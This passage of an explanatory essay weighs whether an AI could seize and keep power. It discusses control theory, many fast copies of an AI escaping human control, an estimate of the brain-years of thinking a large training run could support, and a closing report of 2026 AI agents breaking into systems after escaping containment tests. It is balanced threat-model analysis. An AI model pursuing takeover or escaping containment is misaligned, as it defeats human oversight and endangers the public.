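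Controlling a system requires observing it frequently and having some way to act on it. Von Neumann hoped that people would learn to control the weather, but 75 years later they still can't. An AI at the start of a takeover attempt would have little influence over the world, and every intervention would risk exposing it. The possibility of control is therefore a better answer to the claim that an AI couldn't keep power than to the claim that it couldn't gain power.

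The complexity theorist objected that some hard problems aren't unstable, so nobody can make them easier by intervening. Go positions and ciphers are examples. Gwern replied that an attacker can get around a cipher by breaking into the computers at either end. Such an attack again depends on access, which good security can deny.

### Many copies

The last premise in Gwern's list, that AIs would have little effect together if each has little effect alone, is one of the weakest. A company that wants another human expert has to find and train one, but it can copy a program in minutes. Hertling gives the example of chess, where he guesses that the world has hundreds or perhaps a few thousand very strong human players, while millions of computers can run the best program.

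Hertling expects the same to happen with an AI that matches a person. If it first needs 10,000 computers, and computing power doubles every 18 months, a single computer will be enough 20 years later. The original 10,000 could then run 10,000 copies, or one copy up to 10,000 times as fast. He thinks that a population of fast minds with different motives could escape human control without a hard takeoff. His timetable relied on a rate of hardware progress that Thorstad expects to end, but developers can also add chips or make the program more efficient.

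Naam would answer that corporations are already superhuman minds. Intel used tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped it design the next ones. Chips improved at a fairly constant rate, and Intel didn't take over the world. But a corporation consists of people who can quit, report crimes or refuse orders, and who depend on the society around them. The history of corporations therefore doesn't settle what a large group of AI systems with a common aim would do.

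Copies have weaknesses too. They tend to make the same mistakes, so a trick that fools one may fool them all. Adding copies doesn't shorten a task whose steps have to happen one after another, such as one that requires waiting for an experiment to finish. People can also defend themselves by running copies of AI systems they trust.

### An estimate in brain-years

We can roughly estimate how much thinking a large AI project's computing power could support. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, that much computation would run a brain for 5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 16,000 years. If the hardware could do this much in 100 days, it could run the equivalent of about 58,000 people thinking day and night.

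The result depends heavily on the estimate for the brain:

| FLOP/s to match a brain | Brain-years from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1.6 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 16,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 160 |
| 10²¹ | 0.016 (about six days) |

Even the central figure is tiny compared with the eight billion brain-years of thinking that humanity does every year. But very little of that thinking goes into preventing an AI takeover, and small groups have seized countries before. In 1519, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. His original force put in only about 1,000 person-years of work, but that figure excludes most of what decided the outcome, including tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic.

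The brain-years figure assumes software as efficient as the brain's, which nobody has, and enough memory and bandwidth to run it. It doesn't include weapons, factories, electricity, money or human helpers. It also treats 16,000 minds working for a year as equal to one mind working for 16,000 years, though many tasks can't be split that way. Most importantly, nobody knows how many brain-years of thinking a takeover would take, or whether any amount would be enough against alert opponents. The estimate isn't a lower or an upper bound on the computation required. It does show that developers can already buy enough computation for a large amount of human-level thinking, if the central estimate is right and the software exists.

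More direct evidence came in 2026, when AI agents broke into real computer systems, in some cases after escaping tests meant to contain them. Large numbers of agents sometimes worked together. This shows that agents can find weaknesses in software without solving worst-case problems, because people write software with mistakes in it. But it doesn't show that AI systems could keep control of those computers once defenders responded, run the power stations and chip factories they depend on, or overcome governments willing to shut down data centres.
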